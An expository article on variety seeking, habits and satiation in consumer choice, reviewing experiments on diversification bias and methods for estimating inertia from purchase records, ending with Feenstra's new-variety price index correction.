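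Purchase records are harder to interpret. In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) checked whether any well-behaved utility function could explain the purchases of 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco. A lifetime plan without habits could explain the purchases of 4.6% of the households. Letting utility also depend on the previous quarter's tobacco raised this to 24.4%, and including the previous two quarters raised it to 91.3%.

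This is weaker support for habits than it looks, because a more flexible model also fits random choices more easily. Crawford calculates that random purchases would fit the three versions about 3%, 25% and 80% of the time. The one-quarter version therefore did no better than chance, and the two-quarter version beat chance by about 11 percentage points. Crawford also warns that adding up purchases over long periods smooths them, which can look like a habit.

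Measuring enjoyment as well as demand helps distinguish habit from satiation. Satiation lowers both, but a habit can raise what people would pay for something while lowering how much they enjoy it. An analyst who saw only the practised diner's willingness to pay would wrongly conclude that the diner was enjoying the soup more.

### When the plan leaves habits out

Suppose a canteen has three equally good dishes and γ is 0.2. A manager who ignores habits rotates the dishes for nine days and expects a total utility of 8.5. If α is really 0.1, the diner gets only 1.5, because each dish creates a habit that goes unsatisfied on two days out of three. Eating the same dish every day would have given 4.9.

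The rotation does worse partly because the model counts shortfalls 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If they counted equally, the rotation would give 3.9, still worse than repeating soup. The model also assumes that eating a good curry does nothing to reduce the wish for soup, which seems too strong an assumption for lunch. Baucells and Sarin expect α to be small for food, and suggest that people adapt more to things like expensive restaurants and better hotels.

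Ignoring the links between periods can also give the wrong long-run pattern. Mitra and Nishimura (2006), in *Intertemporally dependent preferences and optimal dynamic behavior*, describe economies in which a model without these links predicts steady movement towards a fixed level, but the best plan keeps fluctuating when consumption in one period makes consumption in the next more valuable.

Baucells and Sarin expect satiation to matter more over short intervals and habits more over long ones. A canteen that tested its rotation for a week could therefore find that diners liked the variety, but fail to detect the habits they would form over several months.

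## Testing whether people enjoy the variety they choose

A canteen manager can find out whether diners want variety by watching what they order or by asking how much they enjoyed their meals. If diners order varied lunches for a week and then wish they had ordered soup every day, their orders are poor evidence of a taste for variety worth including in a formula.

### Three snacks at once or one at a time

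Itamar Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990) compared simultaneous choice, where people pick several items in advance, with sequential choice, where they pick each one just before consuming it. In his snack experiment, 64% of those who chose in advance picked three different snacks, as did 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated the experiment with 378 students in classes that met weekly. The six snacks included Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips.

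| How students chose | Average number of different snacks | Share who picked three different snacks |
|---|---|---|
| One each week | 1.61 | 8% |
| One each week, with a record of earlier choices | 1.66 | 16% |
| All three at once | 2.27 | 45% |
| All three at once, after tasting every snack | 2.29 | 46% |
| All three at once, knowing samples would follow | 2.14 | 34% |

Read and Loewenstein call this gap the diversification bias, because they think people plan more variety than they will want. To show that it is a bias, they had to rule out sensible reasons for it. Students who saw their earlier choices did not vary their snacks significantly more, so forgetting does not explain the low variety in sequential choice. Students who were about to get samples had little to learn from choosing different snacks, but they chose almost as much variety as the others.

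Tasting the snacks first also made no difference, which Read and Loewenstein treat as evidence against the idea that students were hedging. This is less convincing, because a taste of a Snickers bar doesn't tell anyone whether they will want one in two weeks. Of 84 students who had chosen in advance, 37 later wanted a different snack at least once, and 31 of those wanted less variety. This doesn't settle the question either, because people who hedge sensibly, like the diner who buys one soup and one curry on Sunday, would do the same.

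### A week that feels like a day

Read and Loewenstein's first explanation is time contraction: people imagine a long gap between snacks as if it were short, so they expect to be more tired of their favourite than they will be. They model this with the CES function by letting ρ rise towards 1 as the gap grows. One formula that does this is

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀) · e^(−kλt),

where t is the gap, ρ₀ applies to things consumed together, and k is the rate at which satiation fades. The number λ is 1 for someone who judges the gap correctly and 0 for someone who ignores it.

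Suppose a diner orders two lunches to be eaten a week apart, and values a portions of soup and b portions of curry at 10a^ρ + 8b^ρ. One of each is worth 18. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and the difference between ρ and 1 halves every day, ρ is 0.996 after a week. Two soups are then worth 19.9, so the diner should have soup both times. But if λ is 0.1, the week feels like 0.7 of a day, so the diner values two soups at only 16.2 and orders one of each. With these numbers, the diner makes this mistake whenever the week feels shorter than about 1.7 days.

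The order in which students scheduled their snacks supports this explanation. Among students who picked two of one snack and one of another, 65% of those who chose in advance put the single snack in the middle, compared with 28% of those who chose week by week. A random order would put it there a third of the time. People who expect to tire of a favourite have a reason to separate its two portions, which hedging alone would not give them.

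Drawing attention to the time between snacks also reduced variety. Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. For the weekly snacks, students chose an average of 2.17 kinds if they considered them first and 1.90 if they had just considered the daily snacks. When 61 students chose real weekly snacks, the averages were 2.29 and 2.00, but the difference was not statistically significant.

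### Candy from one house or two

The other explanation is choice bracketing, which means people judge choices differently when they see them as a set. Read and Loewenstein tested it on 38 trick-or-treaters. Thirteen children could take two candy bars at one house, and all took two different kinds. The other 25 took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, and only 12 ended up with different kinds.

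Hedging and satiation can't easily explain this, because both groups went home with two bars to eat whenever they liked. The children who visited two houses chose two different bars about as often as if they had tossed a coin for each choice. The sample was small, and the researchers assigned children to groups by the direction they were walking, but the difference was very large.

The way a menu groups its options can also affect how varied people's choices are. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that people spread their choices across the groups they perceive, and that small changes in presentation can alter those groups. A canteen might therefore get more varied orders just by listing its three soups under separate headings.

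Later work broadly supports bracketing. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) repeated, with 896 Americans, seven studies from a 1999 review of the subject, and replicated six of the original findings. *Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001) offered people three gambles with different expected values. People who chose several gambles at once took far more of the low-value ones than people who chose one at a time, and enjoyed the results less. A future change of taste seems unlikely to make a worse gamble worth choosing.

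### Songs that people like less

People also choose variety they don't enjoy when they choose one item at a time. *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999) found that people switched to options they liked less, even though they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. The less-liked options did not make the favourites seem better by contrast.

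In one of their experiments, 59 people rated 12 songs and then made 20 choices, listening to each song as they chose it. They picked from three songs for ten of the choices and from six for the other ten. The set of six added three songs the person had rated poorly, which the researchers expected nobody to choose. The table gives the results, with enjoyment on a 100-point scale.

| Song's rank on the menu | Share of choices from three songs | Enjoyment | Share of choices from six songs | Enjoyment |
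|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81 | 35% | 82 |
| 2 | 29% | 64 | 26% | 68 |
| 3 | 21% | 39 | 16% | 42 |
| 4 to 6 | – | – | 23% | 23 |

These figures imply an average enjoyment of about 67 with three songs and 59 with six. People with six songs could have ignored the extra ones, but 38 of the 59 people in that group chose the worst one at least once.

Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, reanalysed the same data. They agree that the longer menu reduced total enjoyment, but argue that it also made any given song more enjoyable. In the table, songs of the same rank score between 1 and 4 points higher on the longer menu. A standard analysis finds no significant effect, while Brown and Feinberg's model estimates a benefit of 12 points.

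The difference arises because the model corrects for people rating only the songs they chose. It estimates how likely someone is to choose each song, then how much they enjoy it, and allows unmeasured influences on the two to be related. The estimated correlation between those influences is −0.96, meaning the unmeasured factors that led people to choose a song almost always made them enjoy it less. This is odd if people choose songs they expect to like. The 12 points depend heavily on this correlation, so they are much weaker evidence than the ratings.

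Brown and Feinberg also found, perhaps more importantly, that people did not seem to be avoiding repetition. The more often people had played a song, the more likely they were to choose it again, even though their enjoyment began to fall after about the second hearing. This could be partly because they had lasting favourites. But Brown and Feinberg suggest that the longer menu distracted people and that they were not seeking variety at all. If so, a formula fitted to these choices would reward giving people songs they dislike.

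In three of Ratner and colleagues' studies, people enjoyed varied sequences less while listening but favoured them when looking back on the whole sequence. Bhargave (2016) offers a possible reason, arguing that people draw more on novel experiences and less on familiar ones when they evaluate after a delay.

### Pauses between songs

Variety might still be worth having when people consume things in quick succession. *Is variety the spice of life?* tested this with 106 people from an online panel. Each person heard nine songs in total, either their favourite repeated or a random mix of their top three. Some heard the songs back to back, and others had a one-minute pause between them. Afterwards they rated the whole experience from 1 to 9.

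| | Favourite only | Mix of three |
|---|---|---|
| Back to back | 4.65 | 7.44 |
| One-minute pauses | 6.21 | 4.33 |

Variety was better than repetition without pauses but worse with them. Recovery from satiation explains why people enjoyed the favourite more with pauses, but not why they enjoyed the mix so much less. The pauses, which were filled with anagrams or a loading bar, may have annoyed people, but that should have affected both groups.

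People looking back also preferred repetition when there were pauses, which seems to contradict Ratner and colleagues. Perhaps people remember variety more favourably only after a longer delay.

Another experiment, with 138 students, tested whether people allow for pauses when they plan. Each student made a slideshow of 16 views from 12 beach photographs, either in advance or one photograph at a time, and rated their enjoyment from −4 to 4.

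| Pause between photographs | Different photographs, chosen in advance | Enjoyment | Different photographs, chosen one at a time | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 seconds | 9.8 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 60 seconds | 9.7 | −0.8 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 90 seconds | 9.6 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 |

Students who planned ahead chose about the same variety however long the pauses were, while those who chose as they went picked less variety when the pauses were longer. This fits time contraction well. An experiment with 70 students and classical music had a similar result. With two-minute pauses, the planners chose 7.25 different pieces on average out of a possible nine, and those who chose as they went picked 5.77.

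The enjoyment ratings are harder to interpret. With 90-second pauses, the planners saw only about one more photograph than the other students, yet their enjoyment was 2.4 points lower. One extra photograph is unlikely to have lowered enjoyment that much. Choosing each photograph also gave the other students some control and something to look forward to, so the gap probably isn't all due to excess variety.

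These pauses lasted a minute or two, but satiation with food can last much longer. *Is variety the spice of life?* cites a Dutch study in which people ate pasta with curried meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and still tired of it considerably. Read and Loewenstein's students, however, seemed happy to repeat a snack after a week. A canteen would have to measure how long people take to want each of its dishes again.

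Etkin and Mogilner (2016) cite several studies in which people enjoyed music, television or photographs more when they saw them as varied. In their own experiments, varied activities made people happier over longer periods but less happy over short ones, because switching activities within a short time made them feel unproductive.

### A second visit to the museum

People may also choose too much variety because they underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating something. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In three of them, participants all did the same activity once, which was visiting a museum exhibit, watching a film or playing a video game, depending on the study. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low in all three studies, even when people enjoyed the repeat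 less than the first time.

O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, describes the museum study in more detail. Researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit in Chicago and sent some of them straight back in. Visitors who only imagined a second visit expected it to be duller, but those who made one enjoyed it about as much as the first.

Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* reports that after watching a virtual tour of a city, 92% of participants chose to see a new city instead of the same one again. Most would give up some of their pay, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat. In two of O'Brien's studies, people gave something up for a new activity when repeating the old one would have been at least as enjoyable.

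People seem to underestimate how much they'll enjoy repeating an experience mainly because they notice new things the second time but can't imagine beforehand what they missed. The underestimate depended on how complex the experience was, so O'Brien's findings apply better to films and museums than to soup, which has fewer details to discover. But people can misjudge simple foods too. Read and Loewenstein describe a 1992 study by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people ate yogurt while listening to the same music every day for a week. They expected to like both much less by the end, but they liked the yogurt more, and their liking for the music fell less than they had predicted.

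More recent work confirms that repetition can still reduce enjoyment. In *Experiencing beauty in everyday life*, people gave repeated experiences an average beauty rating of 4.23, compared with 4.50 for others. The result may depend on when researchers ask for ratings. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that liking tends to fall in studies where people judge an image every time they see it, and to rise in studies where they judge it only after seeing it repeatedly. A canteen that asked for a rating after every lunch might therefore make its diners seem more bored than they would otherwise be.

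Changing how people consume something can also increase their enjoyment. O'Brien's 2026 review describes an experiment in which people enjoyed popcorn more when they ate it with chopsticks, but the benefit was gone by the second round. A formula that counted only varieties of food would not capture this change, because the popcorn was the same throughout.

### Enjoyment, memory or choice

Someone writing a formula has to decide whether it should reward enjoyment at the time, a good memory or the choice itself. Suppose a diner eats three lunches, each a week apart, and satiation fades completely in between. Soup gives 10 units of enjoyment, curry 8 and salad 7. The diner remembers the first serving of a dish in full but a repeat only half as well.

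| Plan | Enjoyment at the time | Value in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, soup, soup | **30** | 20 |
| Soup, curry, soup | 28 | 23 |
| Soup, curry, salad | 25 | **25** |

This diner would enjoy the meals most by having soup every time, but would have better memories of three different dishes. If they chose as most of Simonson's participants did, they would pick three different dishes when ordering in advance but repeat at least one when choosing each dish on the day.

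The argument for measuring enjoyment at the time is that the diner has to live through every lunch. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) discusses a framework in which a rational person maximises the sum of their enjoyment at each moment. Memory is a poor guide to that total because people looking back pay little attention to how long a pleasure or pain lasted. But momentary ratings leave out anything that matters to people later. For example, some people book a night in a freezing ice hotel mainly to have had the experience.

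Memories can give pleasure for years, and people use them to decide what to do again. This is a better reason to value memory when planning a holiday than when choosing lunch, since few people spend much time reminiscing about an ordinary lunch. A planner can add the pleasure of remembering to enjoyment at the time by giving the memory column a weight w. In the example, soup every time is best if w is below 2/3, and three different dishes are best if w is above 1.5. Between those values, the best sequence is soup, curry, soup.

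Rewarding choice has a different justification, which is that people are entitled to decide for themselves. A diner may order curry out of curiosity or for health reasons, which an enjoyment rating would not measure. But the same person can make conflicting choices. Read and Loewenstein imagine someone who prefers an orange to a candy bar, but prefers one of each to two oranges. If this person had one of each and considered the candy bar by itself, they would pay to exchange it for an orange. They would then have two oranges and, considering them together, would pay to exchange one back for a candy bar.

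In practice people remember what they have just done, so few would keep paying. A planner who wants to follow their choices still has to decide which ones count. Choices made on the day avoid the errors of planning ahead, and they led to more enjoyment in the slideshow experiment. But they are not always reliable, since the people who kept picking songs they disliked were choosing one song at a time.

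## Estimating variety seeking from purchase records

Few canteens ask diners to rate every lunch, but most have records of what people bought. Analysts can use these records to estimate variety seeking, where choosing something makes a person less likely to choose it again soon, or inertia, where it makes them more likely to. Both are causal claims, but the records show only the order of purchases.

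A household that buys soup, curry, soup and curry may be avoiding whatever it had last. But the shop may have discounted the two dishes in alternate weeks or run out of soup twice, or two people with different favourites may take turns shopping. Four soups in a row could also come from a long promotion, a habit or a lasting taste.

### Variety seekers who look loyal

Differences in taste can hide variety seeking completely. Suppose a buyer switches away from their last purchase with probability V, and otherwise chooses soup (A) over curry (B) with a fixed probability θ. Then

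P(A after A) = (1 − V)θ

P(A after B) = V + (1 − V)θ.

Let V be 0.25 for everyone. Half the buyers like soup, with θ = 0.9, and half like curry, with θ = 0.1.

| | Soup lovers | Curry lovers | All buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup's share of purchases | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Soup after soup | 67.5% | 7.5% | 52% |
| Soup after curry | 92.5% | 32.5% | 48% |

Every buyer is 25 percentage points less likely to choose soup after soup than after curry. But 74% of the people who have just bought soup are soup lovers, so in the pooled records soup follows soup slightly more often than it follows curry, and a population of variety seekers looks slightly inertial. If V were zero, soup would follow soup 82% of the time.

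In 1981 the economist James Heckman distinguished two reasons why past choices predict later ones: a past choice may change the next one (structural state dependence) or only reveal a lasting taste (spurious state dependence). Here the two work in opposite directions and would cancel out at a V of about 0.27, leaving pooled records that look like coin tosses. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* similarly finds, in simulated data, that variety seeking across a whole population looks like choice that ignores the past.

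Keeping each household's purchases separate solves much of the problem. A buyer who ignores past purchases is equally likely to produce the sequences ABAB and AABB, whatever their tastes, because both contain two soups and two curries. In the example, 7.2% of four-purchase sequences are ABAB and 1.2% are AABB. In 1985 the econometrician Gary Chamberlain used such comparisons to remove fixed tastes from a standard model of choice.

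An analyst can also shuffle each household's purchases at random and recalculate the repeat rate. Shuffling removes any effect of order but preserves the effect of tastes. In long records from this population, soup would follow soup 62% of the time after shuffling and 52% of the time in the real order. The gap shows variety seeking that was not visible in the pooled figures.

Both tests assume that tastes stay fixed throughout the record. Someone who craves soup for a fortnight and then curry for a fortnight would produce too many AABBs, and neither test could distinguish the change in taste from inertia.

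### Models of brand switching

The formula above is the two-brand version of a model that Moshe Givon published in 1984. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

V = P(A after B) − P(A after A),

so an analyst can in principle calculate V for each household. A negative V means inertia. The difficulty is the number of purchases this requires. For a soup lover in the example, 20 purchases give an estimate of V with a standard error of about 0.17, which is too large to distinguish 0.25 from zero.

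Short records also bias the estimate. Suppose diners toss a coin each day for three days to choose between soup and curry. For each diner who has soup on either of the first two days, we can calculate the share of those soups that were followed by soup the next day. These shares average 42%, not 50%, so people who choose at random look like variety seekers. Treating households separately to avoid the false inertia that pooling creates can therefore produce false variety seeking.

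Givon's model treats all switches alike. In 1985 James Lattin and Leigh McAlister allowed for the possibility that someone tired of lentil soup may not want tomato soup either. Let πⱼ be the probability of choosing product j when the past has no effect, and Sᵢⱼ the value of the features that products i and j share. The probability of choosing j after i is then

(πⱼ − V·Sᵢⱼ) / (1 − V·Σₖ Sᵢₖ),

where a product shares all its own value with itself, so Sᵢᵢ = πᵢ.

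Suppose π is 0.4 for lentil soup, 0.3 for tomato soup and 0.3 for curry. The two soups share features worth 0.2, lentil soup and curry share none, and V is 0.5. After someone buys lentil soup, the chance of buying it again falls from 40% to 29%. The chance of buying curry rises from 30% to 43%, and the chance of buying tomato soup falls from 30% to 29%.

This model can show which products substitute for one another, but it needs a lot of data. With two products, it has three unknowns, and the switching rates provide only two numbers to estimate them. With three products, there are six unknowns and six switching rates, so the model can fit the rates even if it is wrong about why people switch.

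In 1986, Barbara Kahn, Manohar Kalwani and Donald Morrison published models in which variety seeking or reinforcement could depend on more than the last purchase. Here too, differences in taste between buyers can look like an effect of past purchases. In the pooled soup example, someone who has just bought soup buys it again 65% of the time if the purchase before that was also soup, but only 38% of the time if it was curry. No buyer in the example is affected by anything before the last purchase, and the earlier purchase helps predict the next one only because it helps to show who likes soup.

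### Inertia that turns into variety seeking

The same person can keep buying one brand at first and seek variety later. *A Dynamic Choice Model of Hybrid Behavior in the Attribute-Space* (Ladron-de-Guevara Martinez, 2001) describes Kapil Bawa's 1990 model of this behavior, which draws on Berlyne's idea that people like something more as it becomes familiar, then less as it becomes too familiar. In Bawa's model, the appeal of repeating a brand depends on how many times in a row the household has bought it.

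Suppose that after buying a dish r times in a row, a buyer has log-odds of 0.5 + 0.8r − 0.2r² of buying it again. The chance of repeating is 75% after one purchase, 79% after two and 75% after three, then falls to 62% after four and 38% after five. A model that uses only the last purchase would estimate an average repeat rate of about 69% and classify this buyer as inertial.

Bawa found this mixed pattern in purchases of facial tissue and paper towels. His model assumes that every switch restarts the process, so a buyer who has one curry after five soups is as ready for soup as if they had never had soup before. Ladron-de-Guevara Martinez considers this assumption too restrictive for products where people switch constantly.

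Pooling households would also hide the pattern. Suppose half of buyers choose soup 90% of the time, half choose it 10% of the time, and none of them responds to past purchases. The chance that the next purchase is soup is then 50% after a run of exactly one soup, 82% after exactly two and 89% after exactly three. Loyalty seems to grow with repetition because the longer runs come mostly from buyers who strongly favour soup.

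These models count purchases but leave out the time between them. In 1998 Pradeep Chintagunta modelled inertia and variety seeking together with purchase timing. The time between purchases matters if satiation fades. If V starts at 0.4 and halves every week, it falls to 0.2 by the next purchase for a household that buys weekly, and to 0.025 for one that buys every four weeks. But purchase dates don't show when people eat the food, and a long gap may mean that the household still had plenty at home or bought from another shop.

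### Allowing for different tastes

Newer studies usually estimate the whole population together while letting each household have its own tastes. In the standard version, the utility of brand j is

βⱼ − α·pⱼ + γ·(1 if j was the last brand bought, 0 otherwise) + a random term,

where βⱼ is the household's lasting taste for the brand, pⱼ is the price and α measures sensitivity to price. A positive γ means inertia and a negative one means variety seeking. If a diner would otherwise choose soup half the time, a γ of 1 raises the chance of soup after soup to 73%, and a γ of −1 lowers it to 27%.

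The result depends on which distributions of taste the model allows. A single bell curve would fit the soup example badly, because it would put many people in the middle, where there are none. The estimated effect of the last purchase could then include some of the soup lovers' loyalty. Michael Keane found in 1997 that estimates of state dependence shrank but didn't disappear as models allowed for more differences between households.

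Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, modelled tastes by combining several bell curves, which can represent separate groups such as soup lovers and curry lovers. They still found inertia in packaged goods, and concluded that passing changes in taste did not explain it. They favoured loyalty as the explanation over the possibilities that people were avoiding the effort of searching or had only just learned which brand they liked.

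Even if the average γ is above zero, some households may still seek variety, because γ can differ between households. The model is also limited because, as *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation* points out, a term for the last purchase leaves the ranking of the other varieties unchanged. In the model, a household tired of lentil soup would be no less likely than before to choose tomato soup over curry.

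### Purchases before the record begins

When a purchase record begins, most households have already been buying the product for years, and the analyst doesn't know how those earlier purchases affected the first one recorded. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem.

Researchers have often used one of two shortcuts. One is to assume that nobody has a last brand when the record begins, so the model attributes the first purchase entirely to taste and price, which makes γ too small. The other is to use the first purchase only to set the last brand, and to treat that brand as if chance had assigned it. A soup lover then seems to have started with soup by accident and kept buying it out of inertia, which makes γ too large.

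*State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) measured these errors using simulated shoppers and two sets of American margarine purchases. The simulations in the table have 2,000 households with at least five purchases each.

| Data | Nobody starts loyal | First brand treated as chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated inertia (true average γ = 1) | 0.71 | 3.58 | 1.01 |
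| Simulated variety seeking (true average γ = −1) | −0.82 | −0.92 | −0.97 |
| Margarine, 429 Denver households | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| Margarine, 1,829 Nielsen households | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |

Their correction assumes that each household's purchases have settled into a long-run pattern. The model can then use the household's tastes and γ to calculate the probability that the household bought each brand just before the record began. For a soup lover in the earlier example, the probability that the last unrecorded purchase was soup would be 74%. The assumption is reasonable for margarine, but less so for a new product or a canteen that has just opened.

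Longer records reduce the problem only slowly because many households rarely switch brands. In one simulation with 30 shopping trips per household, 45% of households never changed brand. The errors became small only when households had about 100 purchases each, whereas the median Nielsen household had 7.

When people are inertial, the two shortcuts give estimates on either side of the truth, so an analyst can use them as rough limits. If the estimates are close together, the correction won't make much difference. This doesn't work for variety seekers. In the simulation, their true γ was −1, and both shortcuts gave estimates too close to zero. The errors were much smaller than for inertial people, though, probably because the first purchase soon stops mattering when people switch often.

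### Finding out what people would otherwise have bought

A better model can't solve the problem by itself. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, prove that choice data alone can never rule out the possibility that past purchases have no effect. If tastes can differ between people and change over time without restriction, they can explain any purchase record. A household that bought soup three times might have done so regardless of what it had bought before.

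Price changes can help estimate variety seeking. Suppose a discount last week led 20 people to buy soup instead of curry, and prices have now returned to normal. In Givon's model, having bought soup rather than curry last week lowers each person's probability of buying soup this week by V, regardless of their tastes. If V is 0.25, soup should have five fewer buyers this week than it would have had without the discount. If people were instead equally inclined to repeat their last purchase, it should have five more.

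This works only if last week's discount affects this week's choices solely by changing what people bought last week. If people stocked up on soup, they may buy curry this week because they still have soup at home, which looks like variety seeking. If the shop left the soup in a prominent place after the discount ended, people may keep buying it, which looks like inertia.

Kong and colleagues combine this assumption about prices with assumptions about tastes to estimate limits without choosing a particular utility function. They studied eight types of product in American shopping records from 2004 to 2007. The table gives their estimates of how many repeat purchases of the leading brand happened only because the household had bought that brand last time.

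| Product | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 21% | 86% |
| Deodorant | 19% | 93% |
| Margarine | 13% | 65% |
| Mayonnaise | 10% | 84% |
| Peanut butter | 14% | 73% |
| Spaghetti sauce | 18% | 59% |
| Toothbrushes | 6% | 100% |
| Yogurt | 23% | 78% |

The ranges are wide even before allowing for sampling error, but they suggest that lasting tastes don't explain all repetition. Kong and colleagues also tried assuming that buying a brand never makes anyone less likely to buy it again. They left this assumption out of their main estimates because, under it, there was usually no population that could explain the data. This may mean that some shoppers seek variety, although a simpler test found no conflict between the assumption and the purchases.

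### Switching brands in a hurricane

Shortages can force people to switch brands even when prices and tastes stay the same. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used 14 hurricanes that led Americans to stock up on bottled water. They did not observe empty shelves directly, but around the time of the storm, the share of purchased brands that households hadn't bought in the preceding months rose from 20% to 30%.

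Levine and Seiler examined 1,430 households that bought water shortly before, during and shortly after a hurricane. Households chose the same brand as on their previous trip 66% of the time before the hurricane and 60% of the time during it. On the first trip afterwards, 68% of purchases matched the brand the household had bought just before the hurricane.

If people were inertial, some would have stayed with the brand they had been forced to buy, and the last figure would have been below 66%. Variety seeking would have raised it, because people would have wanted to switch away from that brand. The small rise was not statistically significant, so the forced purchase seems to have had no effect on average, although opposite effects on inertial and variety-seeking households could have cancelled out.

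Yet when Levine and Seiler applied the standard model to purchases of bottled water, they found about as much inertia as Simonov and colleagues had found for margarine. They suggest that the model may not have fully captured differences in taste, or that past discounts may have coincided with lasting advertising and shelf placement. For bottled water, the hurricanes are better evidence than the model because they changed what people bought for reasons unrelated to taste. But people may respond differently to food with more flavour, or to a brand they chose freely.

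Repetition may also result from not knowing about the alternatives. In *The Asymmetric Information Model of State Dependence*, people first decide whether to find out about another option, and compare the options only if they do. Unlike in the traditional model, changing the utility of both options by the same amount affects the chance of repeating a choice. Kong and colleagues tested a related explanation using purchases made while a shop was displaying a rival brand, which should have made the rival easy to find. Their lowest estimate of loyalty was above zero in six of the eight product groups, though sampling error could explain this in two of those six.

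### Brands, flavours and times of day

Whether people seem to seek variety also depends on what counts as the same product. Suppose a household buys lentil soup, then tomato, then lentil, then tomato again, all made by one company. It buys the same brand every time but switches flavour with each purchase. An analyst who recorded only brands would have missed much of the switching that Inman found in tortilla chips and cake mix.

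Ladron-de-Guevara Martinez estimated separate effects for different attributes of fabric softener. For most attributes, people were inertial at first and then sought variety, as in Bawa's model. People could well tire of a fabric softener's scent.

People also buy several varieties at once, so there may be no single last purchase. In an experiment reported in *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation*, 101 students could buy up to six packets of corn chips a week for seven weeks, choosing among eight varieties. They rarely bought only one. They were told to buy only for themselves, which avoids the problem of family members with different tastes.

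So many students dropped out towards the end that the researchers didn't test how well their model predicted later purchases. Letting preferences shift suddenly improved the model's fit, but without that test the improvement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Gullo, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Variety-Seeking and Time of Day*, analysed millions of supermarket purchases and found that the same household buys less variety in the morning than in the evening, which they attribute to the body's daily rhythms. If a household changed its shopping time halfway through the record, a model that ignored time of day would wrongly show a change in the household's taste for variety.

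### Checks and the direction of each error

An analyst should first compare the actual order of each household's purchases with a shuffled one, then add prices, promotions and lasting tastes to the model. The table shows how the main errors affect the estimate and how to check for them.

| Error | Usual effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling people with different tastes | Too much inertia | Shuffle purchases within each household |
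| Calculating V separately from short records | Too much variety seeking | Apply the same calculation to shuffled records |
| Assuming nobody starts loyal | γ too close to zero | Try the other shortcut, then correct the starting brand |
| Treating the starting brand as chance | Too much inertia, but little error for variety seekers | Drop households with few purchases and see if γ falls |
| Ignoring discounts that alternate between brands | Too much variety seeking | Include current prices and displays |
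| Ignoring promotions that last several trips | Too much inertia | Include current prices and displays |
| Ignoring food stored at home | Too much variety seeking after discounts | Use quantities and the time between purchases |
| Combining people who take turns to buy | Too much variety seeking | Repeat the analysis for people who live alone |
| Combining flavours under one brand | Too much inertia | Repeat the analysis by flavour |

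Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that past purchases have no effect. A canteen can get better evidence by taking soup off the menu on randomly chosen days and comparing the next day's orders with those after ordinary days. If 40 diners had to have curry instead of soup and V is 0.25, about ten more of them than usual should order soup the next day. If they are inertial, fewer than usual should order it.

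## Putting a value on additional varieties

A canteen manager may know exactly how diners switch between soup and curry without knowing how much they would value a third dish. Statistical agencies have the same problem with new products. A price index compares prices in two periods, but a product introduced between them has a price only in the second. If the agency leaves the product out until it has two prices, the index doesn't capture the benefit of its arrival.

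In 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested treating a new product as if it had been on sale all along, at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. Economists call that price the reservation price. The product's arrival then counts as a price cut, from the reservation price to the actual one.

Suppose the canteen introduces curry at £5 and sells 40 portions a day, and every extra £1 on the price would reduce daily sales by ten. Nobody would buy curry at £9, so that is the reservation price. The keenest diner would have paid almost £4 more than £5, and the least keen almost nothing more. The average gain is £2 a portion, so the total gain, called the consumer surplus, is £80 a day.

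The reservation price is hard to estimate because the canteen has never charged £9. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated reservation prices by modelling in detail the demand for individual products, including Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. Broda and Weinstein (2004), in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, call such estimates extremely precise, but say that nobody could collect enough data to make them for the tens of thousands of goods in a national price index.

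### Feenstra's correction

In 1994 Robert Feenstra found a way to value new products without estimating reservation prices. He assumed CES preferences, under which people buy some of a product at any price. The reservation price is therefore infinite, but if σ is above 1, sales fall quickly enough as the price rises that the consumer surplus is finite.

*Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2019) starts the derivation from the CES price index, with a weight bᵢ for how much people like dish i.

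1. The index satisfies P^(1−σ) = Σ bᵢ · pᵢ^(1−σ). Each dish's term, divided by the sum, equals its share of spending.
2. Let λ be the share of spending that goes to dishes sold in both periods, and let C be the price index for those dishes alone. Then λ = C^(1−σ)/P^(1−σ).
3. Rearranging gives P = C · λ^(1/(σ−1)).
4. Doing this for both periods and dividing gives

P₁/P₀ = (C₁/C₀) · (λ₁/λ₀)^(1/(σ−1)).

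C₁/C₀ is an ordinary price comparison that uses only dishes with two prices. The other factor, Feenstra's correction, depends only on spending shares and σ.

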